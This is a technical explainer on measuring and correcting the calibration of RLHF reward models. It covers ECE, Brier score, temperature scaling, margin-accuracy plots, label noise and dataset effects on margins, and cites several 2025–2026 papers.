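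Athene-RM-70B's results by subject show how much the labels can matter. On votes from Chatbot Arena, its accuracy is 66.9% for code, 66.5% for instruction following and 68.6% for mathematics, so subject seems to make almost no difference. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* also tested it on pairs where an automatic check had established which response was correct, and there it scored 68% on code, 62% on instruction following and 79% on mathematics. The two tests also use different responses, but disagreement among voters would shrink the differences between subjects in the Arena results.

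Careful judges can determine whether the labels are correct, but even with perfect labels, accuracy doesn't measure overconfidence. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the correct sentence scores 0.01 higher than the one with the wrong word, which counts as fully correct. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would raise a confidence of 0.6 to 0.98 without changing the model's accuracy in any category or its Ties score.

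## Calibration curves and calibration error

A calibration curve can reveal overconfidence, which accuracy doesn't measure. It plots how often people preferred a response against the model's predicted probability that they would. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal.

### From scored pairs to a curve

To draw the curve, a developer computes the signed margin of each held-out pair, passes it through the logistic function, and groups pairs with similar probabilities into bins. Each bin becomes one point. Its horizontal position is the average predicted probability in the bin, and its height is the share of labels that favour the first response. The average is better than the bin's midpoint. If the pairs in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 average 0.99, plotting them at 0.95 makes the model look 4 percentage points less confident than it is.

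Preference datasets often list the preferred response first, which makes the curve meaningless. The label is then 1 for every pair, so the observed share is 100% in every bin and the curve is a horizontal line along the top of the plot. Even pairs where the model gave the preferred response a probability of only 0.2 appear at 100%.

One solution, which *RewardUQ* uses, is to enter each pair a second time with the responses swapped. If the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.7, the pair appears once at 0.7 with the label 1 and once at 0.3 with the label 0. The other solution is to plot accuracy against confidence, which doesn't depend on the order of the responses. The horizontal axis then runs from 0.5 to 1 instead of 0 to 1.

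The following made-up results for 1,000 pairs use confidence and accuracy:

| Confidence bin | Pairs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 150 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 150 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 300 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

This model is overconfident in every bin. On the two-sided plot, the last row becomes a point at 0.96 with a height of 0.86, and the swapped copies add a point at 0.04 with a height of 0.14. A line through the two points has a slope of 0.78, compared with 1 for the diagonal. An overconfident model therefore produces a line that is too flat on a two-sided plot, above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. An underconfident model produces an S-shaped curve that is too steep in the middle.

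The swapped copies add no information, because the left half of the plot is the right half rotated. The accuracy of 86% in the last row comes from 300 pairs, so its error bar is 3.9 points. Counting the copies as new pairs would incorrectly reduce it to 2.8 points. When resampling the test set for error bars, the developer has to keep each pair and its copy together.

Swapped copies also require an even number of equal-width bins. With five bins from 0 to 1, the middle one runs from 0.4 to 0.6. A pair with a probability of 0.55 falls into it twice, at 0.55 with one label and at 0.45 with the opposite label. The average prediction and the observed share in this bin are therefore always 0.5. If a model gave a confidence of 0.55 to pairs it ranked correctly 90% of the time, the plot would not show the error.

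### ECE, Brier score and log loss

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of pairs in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. For the table above,

$$0.15(0.01) + 0.15(0.05) + 0.2(0.08) + 0.2(0.10) + 0.3(0.10) = 0.075.$$

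Because every gap has the same sign, the ECE also equals the average confidence of 78.8% minus the overall accuracy of 71.3%. When some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, this difference is smaller than the ECE.

The Brier score and the log loss need no bins. Write $c_i$ for the confidence on pair $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the model ranked the pair correctly and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[y_i \log c_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-c_i)\big].$$

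The log loss is the Bradley-Terry training loss computed on held-out pairs. Swapping the two responses changes neither measure, so both work on a dataset that always lists the preferred response first.

Unlike ECE, both measures also depend on how well the model separates pairs it ranks correctly from pairs it ranks wrongly. The next table compares the example model with two others that rank every pair the same way but assign different confidence. For simplicity, the table gives every pair in a bin the bin's average confidence.

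| Model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 0.075 | 0.198 | 0.600 |
| Confidence of 0.713 on every pair | 0 | 0.205 | 0.599 |
| Confidence of almost exactly 0.5 on every pair | 0.213 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The model with a constant confidence of 0.713 has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for deciding which pairs to trust. The example model has a better Brier score because its confident predictions are right more often than its hesitant ones. The two models have almost the same log loss because the penalty for an error made with a confidence of 0.96 is 3.2 under log loss and at most 1 under the Brier score.

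An uninformative model can therefore have a small ECE, and a model with a good Brier score can still be poorly calibrated. Only 0.007 of the example model's Brier score of 0.198 comes from the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The other 0.191 would remain if every gap were zero, because the model's scores don't distinguish the 14% of its most confident rankings that are wrong from the rest. Reporting ECE with one of the other two measures covers both problems.

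### Equal-width and equal-count bins

The bins in the example have equal widths. Alternatively, the pairs can be sorted by confidence and divided into bins with equal numbers of pairs. Equal-width bins are easier to read, but some may be almost empty. In *RewardUQ*, for example, the smaller models' preference probabilities cluster around 0.5, which leaves few pairs for judging their confident predictions. Equal-count bins all have similar error bars, but a bin can cover a very wide range of confidence where pairs are scarce.

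Either method can hide errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. Suppose 1,000 pairs fall into four groups:

| Pairs | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The ECE is 0.052 when computed on the four groups separately. Equal-width bins put the last two groups in one bin, from 0.9 to 1.0, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.95, and the ECE falls to 0.020. Five equal-count bins of 200 pairs separate those two groups but merge the first two, whose combined average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, and the ECE is 0.032.

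Merging bins can never raise the ECE, so a developer can make a model look better by using fewer bins. An ECE is hard to interpret without the number and type of bins. A result that barely changes when the developer switches bin types is a good sign. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out between different kinds of pairs with equal confidence, so a model can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident on subtle pairs.

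### Small samples make calibration look worse

Using more bins creates a different problem. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and has a confidence of about 0.8 on all 400 pairs in a test set. Ten equal-count bins contain 40 pairs each. The standard error of the accuracy in one bin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{40}} \approx 0.063.$$

Some bins will have an accuracy above 0.8 and others below it by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these deviations add up instead of cancelling. If the deviations are normally distributed, their average absolute size is about 0.8 times the standard error, which gives a perfectly calibrated model an expected ECE of about 0.05.

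| Pairs in ten bins | Pairs per bin | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 40 | 0.05 |
| 1,600 | 160 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

This matters when a developer compares ECE across categories. With 100 subtle pairs and 1,000 ordinary ones, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.10 on the subtle pairs and 0.03 on the ordinary ones, only because the number of pairs differs.

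Simulation shows how much of an ECE could be due to chance. For each pair, the developer draws a simulated result that is correct with probability equal to the model's confidence, then computes the ECE from these results using the same bins. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ECEs to expect from a calibrated model. If the test set includes swapped copies, the developer draws once per pair and gives the copy the opposite label.

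In the first table of this section, the expected ECE under perfect calibration is about 0.021, well below the observed 0.075. Subtracting 0.021 from 0.075 would overcorrect, because chance inflates the ECE much only in bins where the true gap is near zero. In a bin with a true gap of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.02, chance raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it.

### Temperature scaling

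If the errors have a simple pattern, one number can correct most of them. Temperature scaling divides every signed margin by a positive constant $T$, the temperature, before applying the logistic function:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{T}\right).$$

A temperature above 1 moves all preference probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away. If someone has multiplied a calibrated model's scores by ten, $T = 10$ restores the original probabilities. The developer chooses the temperature with the lowest log loss on labelled pairs not used for training or testing.

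For the overconfident example model, the best temperature is about 1.7. It lowers a confidence of 0.96 to 0.87 and one of 0.85 to 0.74. The ECE falls from 0.075 to 0.011 and the log loss from 0.600 to 0.566. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement because the temperature was fitted and tested on the same pairs.

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the added constant $b$. With signed margins, $b$ has to be zero because otherwise the probabilities that $A$ beats $B$ and that $B$ beats $A$ would not add up to 1.

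Some papers write the formula with a multiplier $\beta$ in place of $1/T$. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use this form of the Bradley-Terry formula for control tasks and call $\beta$ itself the temperature, so a higher temperature in their notation makes the probabilities more extreme. They interpret $\beta$ as how consistently an annotator follows their own preferences. Comparisons alone can't separate this consistency from the scale of the scores, because doubling $\beta$ and halving every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

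Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, apply the same idea to language models that judge other models' answers. Their judges grade two answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and the average difference $s$ becomes a win probability $\sigma(\beta s)$. The usual method records a plain win, which treats grades of 9 and 8 like grades of 8 and 2. With plain wins, eight judges ranked 55 chatbots in nearly the same order as human voters, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98. But the resulting ratings differed from the human ones by an average of 27 to 63 points on the Elo scale. The gaps between strong and weak chatbots were too wide, which is the kind of error a single scaling constant can correct. With calibrated probabilities, the average error was 17.9 points.

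Temperature scaling never changes which response scores higher, so accuracy stays the same in every category. It also preserves the order of pairs by confidence. A developer who keeps the 500 most confident pairs will keep the same 500 after scaling, although a fixed threshold such as 0.9 will select fewer pairs if $T$ is above 1. One temperature can't correct both overconfidence on code and underconfidence on chat, and two pairs with the same margin will still have the same confidence.

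Temperature scaling also does little for the policy. In the usual form of RLHF, the policy is trained to maximise its expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the original language model. Dividing all rewards by 1.7 has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by 1.7. The policy stays closer to the original model everywhere, but a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one still does. When a developer generates several responses and keeps the best-scoring one, scaling has no effect.

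### Preferences that depend on hidden context

If training could set each pair's margin freely, the predicted probabilities would match the share of people who prefer each response. But a reward model gives each response one score, so the margins of different pairs depend on each other. With three responses, the margin between $A$ and $C$ must equal the margin between $A$ and $B$ plus the margin between $B$ and $C$. People's choices may not fit this rule when they depend on something that isn't in the model's input.

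Suppose users ask how to sort a list in Python. Response $A$ is a long tutorial, $B$ is a short program with comments, and $C$ is a single line of code. Beginners make up 60% of the users and rank them $A$, $B$, $C$. Experts make up the other 40% and rank them $B$, $C$, $A$. The reward model sees only the prompt and the responses, not who is asking. If each pair appears equally often, unlimited training data lead to these probabilities:

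| Comparison | Users who prefer the first response | Bradley-Terry probability |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ over $B$ | 60% | 42% |
| $A$ over $C$ | 60% | 78% |
| $B$ over $C$ | 100% | 82% |

All three probabilities are wrong by about 18 points, and the model ranks $B$ above $A$ although most users prefer $A$. The model learns these probabilities because the loss is lowest when each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. $A$ wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two responses, a total of 1.2, and the predicted 0.42 and 0.78 also add up to 1.2. More labels would only bring the model closer to the same wrong probabilities.

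When preferences depend on unseen context and training draws pairs uniformly, Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by their average chance of winning, known as the Borda count, rather than by their average value to people. In the example, the average chances are 60% for $A$, 70% for $B$ and 20% for $C$. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the general result, which *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises.

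Temperature scaling can't reverse the order of $A$ and $B$. Including whether the user is a beginner in the model's input would solve the problem, since each group's choices follow a single ranking. A model like the one in *CAMEL*, which processes both responses together instead of scoring them separately, could also learn all three percentages.

Shi and colleagues tested how far Bradley-Terry training can shift the predictions of a model that starts out accurate. They used a small language model rather than a reward model. When a simulated robot pushes a cube past a protected object, the model predicts which of 12 outcomes will occur, such as the cube reaching the target or falling off the table. For each layout and push, they ran 80 combinations of friction, delay and measurement error, so they knew how often each outcome occurred.

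They then continued training on comparisons in which a simulated judge chose whichever of two possible outcomes was closer to the actual result of that run. The training applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the model's outcome probabilities. This treats outcomes that win more comparisons as more likely to occur, but an outcome that never occurs can still win if it is closer to the actual result than the alternative. The actual result is the hidden context here, because it determines the judge's choice and the model never sees it.

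Before training on the comparisons, the model gave 0.8% of its probability to outcomes that none of the 80 runs produced. After training on 64 comparisons per condition, it gave them 39% in one trial and 43% in another. Using 1,024 comparisons per condition didn't help. The researchers had calculated beforehand that the loss would be lowest when this share was about 38%. When they trained on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for the judge's rule, the share stayed below 1%, so the comparisons were not the cause.

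After this change, the Brier score for the outcome probabilities rose from 0.007 to between 0.109 and 0.122, while their ECE rose from 0.002 to only about 0.04. The ECE stayed small because the misplaced probability was spread over many outcomes, so the error for each was small. The most likely outcome was still correct in about 94% of conditions, compared with 95% before, so checking only the top prediction would have missed the errors in the probabilities.

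The experiment used one model and one artificial judge, and its probabilities describe physical events rather than people's preferences. It shows that the distortion can be large and that more data may not remove it, but not how large it is in real reward models. That depends on how much annotators' preferences vary with context missing from the training data.

### Calibration figures from 2026

Published ECE figures for reward models often measure different things. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an ECE on RewardBench of 26.7% for its baseline, the general language model Qwen-2.5-32B, and 5.2% for its best model, the version with extra training on quality labels. Neither figure describes a calibration curve for preference probabilities.

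The model rates one response at a time and spreads its probability over the ratings from 1 to 9. For the calibration test, the researchers grouped the ratings into bad (1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) and good (7 to 9), and compared the predictions with quality labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. An ECE of 5.2% means the model's confidence about a response's quality level is off by about 5 percentage points on average. The version with extra training had an advantage on this test because that training used the same three levels.

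The accuracies reported with these errors, 69.6% for the baseline and 90.9% for the best model, probably also refer to quality levels. The extra training lowered accuracy on ordinary RewardBench pairs from 91.3% to 88.9%.

The best model may be about as confident as the baseline, despite its lower ECE. If both models are overconfident throughout, each one's average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, which is about 96% for both. In that case, the extra training would have made the model's high confidence more justified without reducing it.

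Turning the model's ratings into a preference probability requires deciding how to treat ties. The paper defines this probability as the chance that the preferred response gets a strictly higher rating. If the model is certain that both responses deserve a 7, that chance is zero whichever response is preferred. Before drawing a calibration curve, a developer could give each response half of the probability of a tie, so that the two preference probabilities add up to 1.

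| Source | What the probability describes | What it was compared with | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, baseline | Quality level of one response | Checked quality labels | 26.7% |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, best model | Quality level of one response | Checked quality labels | 5.2% |
| *RewardUQ*, several methods | Which of two responses is better | RewardBench's verified labels | Below 10% |
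| Shi and colleagues, before comparisons | Chance of a hazard in a robot push | Simulated frequencies | 1.5% |
| Shi and colleagues, after comparisons | Chance of a hazard in a robot push | Simulated frequencies | 7.7% and 9.5% |

Only the *RewardUQ* figure is for preference probabilities. It is based on verified labels, so it doesn't imply a low ECE on ordinary annotators' votes.

### Other meanings of calibration

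Several papers use "reward calibration" for something other than matching probabilities to frequencies. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean removing length bias from scores. The method estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it from each response's score. Suppose 200-word responses average 1.0 and 400-word responses average 1.6. If a 400-word response beats a 200-word one by 0.5, the correction subtracts the 0.6 difference in averages from that margin, and the shorter response wins by 0.1.

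Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change rankings. Across 33 reward models, it raised the average RewardBench score by 3.1 points, with individual changes ranging from −1.0 to +9.2. It assumes that the true quality of responses doesn't depend on their length, so it removes part of a real preference where people have good reason to prefer longer answers. Huang and colleagues measured rankings and the results of later training, so their gains aren't evidence that a model with a confidence of 0.8 is right 80% of the time.

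*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibrated reward" to mean a response's rank among other responses to the same prompt. The method samples responses from the original language model and computes the share that score lower than the given response, counting ties as half. This puts all prompts on the same scale from 0 to 1 and cancels the arbitrary constant that a reward model can add to a prompt's scores. The result resembles a probability, but calculating it uses no human choices beyond those used to train the reward model.

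Ranks can greatly exaggerate small differences. If 100 sampled responses all score within 0.01 of each other, the best one has a calibrated reward near 1 and the worst has one near 0, but the Bradley-Terry probability that the best is preferred to the worst is still almost exactly 0.5. Ranks suit Balashankar and colleagues, who want the policy's responses to beat the original model's as often as possible by the reward model's own scores, but they would be a poor measure of confidence on subtle pairs.

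Calibration can also refer to a chatbot's stated confidence. A calibrated chatbot is right 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure. Testing this requires correct answers as labels, rather than preferences. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that chatbots stated higher confidence after RLHF. They traced the increase partly to reward models, based on tests of ArmoRM (2024) and others.

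The researchers took responses from RewardBench and added a random confidence rating to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same response differed only in this rating, ArmoRM scored the high-confidence copy above the other 97% of the time for good responses and 87% of the time for bad ones. In another test, the bad response in each pair had a high rating and the good one had a low rating. ArmoRM then preferred the bad response in 59% of pairs, compared with 8% without ratings.

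Leng and colleagues use "calibrated" to describe a reward model trained to prefer high stated confidence on good responses and low stated confidence on bad ones. Such a model may still produce badly calibrated preference probabilities. A reward model with a low ECE on ordinary pairs can also teach a chatbot to overstate its confidence, because those pairs rarely contain confidence ratings and the calibration curve doesn't cover them.

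## Accuracy against reward margin

On a calibration curve, every pair with a reward margin above 2.2 falls between a confidence of 0.9 and 1. Margins of 3 and 7, for example, are less than 5 percentage points apart. The errors that matter most to a policy have large margins, so it helps to plot accuracy against the margin itself, which spreads these pairs out.

### Drawing the plot

A developer computes the absolute margin of every held-out pair, sorts the pairs by it and divides the list into bins with equal numbers of pairs. Each bin becomes one point, with its average margin as the horizontal position and its accuracy as the height. The developer then draws the curve $1/(1+e^{-m})$ over the points. This is the accuracy that a calibrated Bradley-Terry model would have at a margin of $m$, so it starts at 50% and approaches 100%. Here are made-up results for 2,000 pairs in five bins, where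 all pairs in a bin have the same margin:

| Margin | Expected accuracy | Observed accuracy | Error bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 54% | ±4.9 |
| 0.7 | 67% | 63% | ±4.7 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 74% | ±4.3 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 83% | ±3.7 |
| 4.5 | 99% | 89% | ±3.1 |

The margins have to be absolute. The signed margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, is positive exactly when the model ranks the pair correctly, so every bin above zero would have an accuracy of 100% and every bin below zero would have 0%. *WildReward* describes a filter that keeps pairs whose chosen-minus-rejected margin exceeds a threshold, and reports an accuracy of 87% on the pairs that remain. Filtering on the signed margin would have left only correctly ranked pairs, so the filter must have used the absolute margin.

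Real bins contain a range of margins, and the last bin is often very wide. A bin's expected accuracy is the average of the curve's values for its pairs, not the curve's value at their average margin. If half the pairs in a bin have a margin of 2 and half have a margin of 8, the expected accuracy is 94%, while the curve at 5 is above 99%. Comparing the bin's accuracy with the curve at 5 would make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident by about 5 percentage points.

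### Margins that are not log-odds

For a Bradley-Terry model, the plot of accuracy against margin and the calibration curve show the same information on different axes, because the logistic function converts each margin into one confidence. The margin plot also works for models whose scores have no such conversion. For example, *WildReward* scores run from 1 to 4, so no margin can exceed 3. The logistic curve doesn't apply to these scores, but accuracy should still rise with the margin.

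Some Bradley-Terry models also need this caution because their developers changed the loss. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, subtract a term $\mu$ inside the logistic function:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected}) - \mu\big).$$

The chosen response's reward now has to exceed the rejected response's by more than $\mu$ before the loss becomes small, which widens the margins. If 80% of annotators prefer one response, the best margin is 1.39 with $\mu = 0$ and 2.15 with $\mu = 1$. A margin of 2.15 in log-odds is a confidence of 0.90, so even a model that learned these labels perfectly would have an accuracy of 80% at that margin, 10 percentage points below the expected curve.

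*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model for role-playing chatbots, is trained with a term that changes from pair to pair. The term is larger when the model's own text generator assigns a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one. Two pairs with equal margins may have had different terms in training, so no single formula converts their margins into probabilities.

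Qin and colleagues also plotted histograms of the signed margins. Many margins fell below zero and most clustered near it. The researchers took this as a lack of confidence that a good reward model shouldn't have, but it may have been appropriate, because the models ranked only 59% to 72% of test pairs correctly. At those accuracies, a calibrated model with the same confidence on every pair would have margins between 0.4 and 0.9. The histograms can't show whether the models' confidence was appropriate because they don't give the accuracy at each margin.

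### Reading the curve

The model is overconfident where points fall below the expected curve and underconfident where they fall above it. If the whole curve looks like the expected one stretched sideways, temperature scaling will correct most of the error.

Sometimes the curve starts flat, with accuracy near 50% up to a margin of perhaps 0.7, where the expected accuracy is 67%. Score differences in that range then have little to do with what annotators chose. They may come from small changes in wording that affect the score but not anyone's preference. Noisy data can make a curve look flat at the start when it isn't, because the expected accuracy at a margin of 0.2 is only 55%, and distinguishing that from 50% takes about 400 pairs.

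A fall in accuracy at the largest margins is more serious if it is real. One possible cause is a feature, such as length, that dominates the score when it is extreme, so that a very long wrong answer beats a short correct one by many points. The fall may also be noise. A drop from 89% to 84% between two bins of 400 pairs each is barely larger than its error bar.

The pairs in the last bin may also be unusual because of how the dataset was built. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) tested a reward model that estimates a robot's progress from camera images. Its accuracy was above 80% for reward differences between 0.06 and 0.7 but fell for larger ones. The researchers traced the fall to their recordings, in which the robot's expert controller switched to random movements as soon as it solved the task.

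The horizontal axis there appears to be the difference in true reward, which the task environment calculates, rather than the model's margin. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) likewise sorted pairs of speech recordings by the difference in their human quality ratings and divided them into equal-count bins. In the lowest bins, even the best conventional reward model ranked at least 40% of pairs wrongly, and errors became much rarer as the difference grew. A developer can use such a plot to find difficult pairs but not to detect overconfidence, because the model's margin on the pairs it ranks wrongly could be 0.1 or 10.

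### Flipped labels and the accuracy ceiling

A curve can also level off below 100%. Suppose someone reverses a random share $f$ of the test labels. A correct ranking now counts as correct only if its label stayed the same, while a wrong ranking counts as correct if its label changed. For a model that was calibrated on the original labels, the accuracy at margin $m$ becomes

$$(1-f)\,\sigma(m) + f\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) = f + (1-2f)\,\sigma(m).$$

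With 10% of labels flipped, the accuracy at a margin of 3 is $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.953$, or 86%, instead of 95%, and it cannot exceed 90% at any margin.

| Margin | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 64% |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 80% |

The 2,000 made-up pairs above follow the pattern for 10% flips. Temperature scaling can't reproduce this pattern, because dividing the margins by a constant only makes the predicted accuracy approach 100% more slowly. With the best temperature for those pairs, about 1.75, the predicted accuracy is 69% at a margin of 1.4, compared with 74% observed, and 93% at a margin of 4.5, compared with 89% observed. The model would be underconfident at moderate margins and still overconfident at large ones.

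A ceiling can come from wrong labels or from the model's own errors. An otherwise calibrated model that reversed its ranking on a random tenth of the pairs would produce the same curve on perfect labels. Telling these causes apart requires checking a sample of the confident errors.

Flipped labels in the training data instead shrink the margins. If 10% of the training labels are also flipped and the model learns the resulting frequencies, a pair that would have had a margin of 3 gets one of 1.83, and no margin exceeds 2.2. The points still lie on the expected curve, but only up to that limit. Accuracy therefore hits a ceiling when the model's confidence doesn't allow for the errors in the test labels, either because its training labels were cleaner or because it became too certain of them.

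*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested the effect on training by swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The average margin shrank steadily as more labels were swapped, but accuracy changed much less. For a model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels swapped and reached chance only at 50%. This follows from the formula, because random swaps move every preference probability towards 0.5 but don't change which response is more popular as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped.

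Real labelling errors are rarely spread so evenly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* simulates annotators who choose the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in score and $\beta$ measures how careful they are. With $\beta = 1$, they mislabel 48% of pairs at a difference of 0.1 but only 5% at a difference of 3. These errors don't create a ceiling, because they disappear as the difference grows. Instead, less careful annotators lead to smaller margins. A ceiling comes from errors that don't depend on the difference, such as a wrong click or a misread instruction.

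*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports noise estimates for public preference datasets from very little to nearly 50%, and describes the noise as concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. Some of this estimated noise may be contested pairs, where neither label is wrong. Either way, a developer can't assume that two datasets have the same accuracy ceiling.

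### Accuracy on the most confident pairs

A short summary of the plot gives the accuracy on the 20% or 50% of pairs with the largest margins, next to the accuracy on all pairs. In the made-up results, accuracy is 89% on the top 20% of pairs, 86% on the top 40% and 73% overall. If accuracy is no higher on the top pairs than on the rest, the margins don't help decide which rankings to trust.

In *WildReward*, a margin threshold of 0.2 kept about half of the pairs from the normal, style-matched part of RM-Bench. Accuracy on that half was 87%, compared with accuracy on all pairs of 77% for the smaller of the paper's two models and 78% for the larger. Accuracy on the discarded half must therefore have been 67% to 70%, so a developer could send those pairs to human judges and keep the model's rankings for the others. After Platt scaling, fitted on half of the data and tested on the rest, the model's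 expected calibration error was 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for the older reward model ArmoRM.

A margin threshold of 0.2 would be meaningless for most other models, and for a Bradley-Terry model it would include pairs with a confidence of only 0.55. The most confident half of pairs is better for comparing models because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded labels, such as "slightly better", and reports a dramatic drop in large-margin errors. It attributes the drop to the models becoming less confident on subtle or ambiguous pairs. But the number of errors above any fixed margin also falls if all the margins shrink, including those on clear pairs. Comparing error rates on the tenth of pairs where each model's margins are largest would separate the two explanations.

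### A model that followed the expected curve

In 2022, Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against reward margin for two models. The model trained and tested on helpfulness comparisons followed the expected curve closely. The model trained and tested on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly underconfident, so its accuracy at a given margin was a little higher than expected.

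Bai and colleagues needed this result to interpret reinforcement learning. If the margins are calibrated and a policy's response scores 2 points above a reference response, people should prefer the policy's response about 88% of the time. They limited the claim to text like the training data and to margins within the plotted range, and found that the scores became less reliable as policies scored higher.

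They usually trained for only one pass through the data, which may have helped because the model's loss on each pair was computed before it had learned from that pair. A model that sees the same pairs repeatedly can reduce its loss by widening the margins on pairs it has memorised, and equally wide margins on new pairs may not be justified.

More recent measurements cover many models but give less detail about the curve. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) evaluated reward models on the four-way choices in RewardBench 2. The Bradley-Terry formula extends to such choices by making each response's probability proportional to $e^{r}$. A response that scores 2 points above each of its three rivals has a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.88 against a single rival. Models with lower calibration error tended to have higher benchmark scores, but the correlation was imperfect, so a high benchmark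 score doesn't guarantee calibrated margins.

### How training data sets the scale of margins

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) provide evidence that a margin of 3 doesn't mean the same thing for every reward model, and that larger margins don't necessarily indicate a better one. They trained four reward models of the same kind, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. For each, they kept the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fixed and trained only a final layer that turns its internal representation into a score. They tested all four models on pairs from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions and responses, with labels from a strong public reward model instead of people.

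| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The model trained on SHP had the smallest margins but was more accurate than two models with larger ones. If the margins are plain differences in score, they also imply enormous overconfidence. A margin of 8.8 corresponds to odds of more than 6,000 to 1, yet the SHP model got over a fifth of the pairs wrong.

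Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test. For any two scoring functions the model could have learned, we can calculate the average squared difference between their margins on the training pairs and divide it by the same average on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. If it is low, two models may agree almost completely on the training data and still disagree on the test. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF both emphasise safety, and Pukdee and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of models trained on them, when tested on general instructions, to this mismatch. A large margin on an unfamiliar kind of pair may therefore reflect a distinction that the training data barely covered.

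The way people assemble the pairs also affects the scale. In best-of-$N$ data, a language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the dataset pairs it with a weaker response. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the same three researchers calculated the margins that the Bradley-Terry loss aims for with such data. Let $F$ be the share of the language model's responses that are no better than a given one. If the rejected response is an independent draw from the language model and no single response is common, the target margin between two responses is

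$$(N-1)\,\log\frac{F(\text{better})}{F(\text{worse})}.$$

For a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 60th, the target grows quickly with $N$:

| Responses per prompt | Target margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 2.84 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 6.08 | 0.998 |

Every row has the same two responses and the same judge's assessment of them, and only the procedure for building the dataset changes. Developers usually take the rejected response from the same $N$ candidates, so the label always matches the judge's assessment, and the margins keep growing until training stops or the model reaches its limits.

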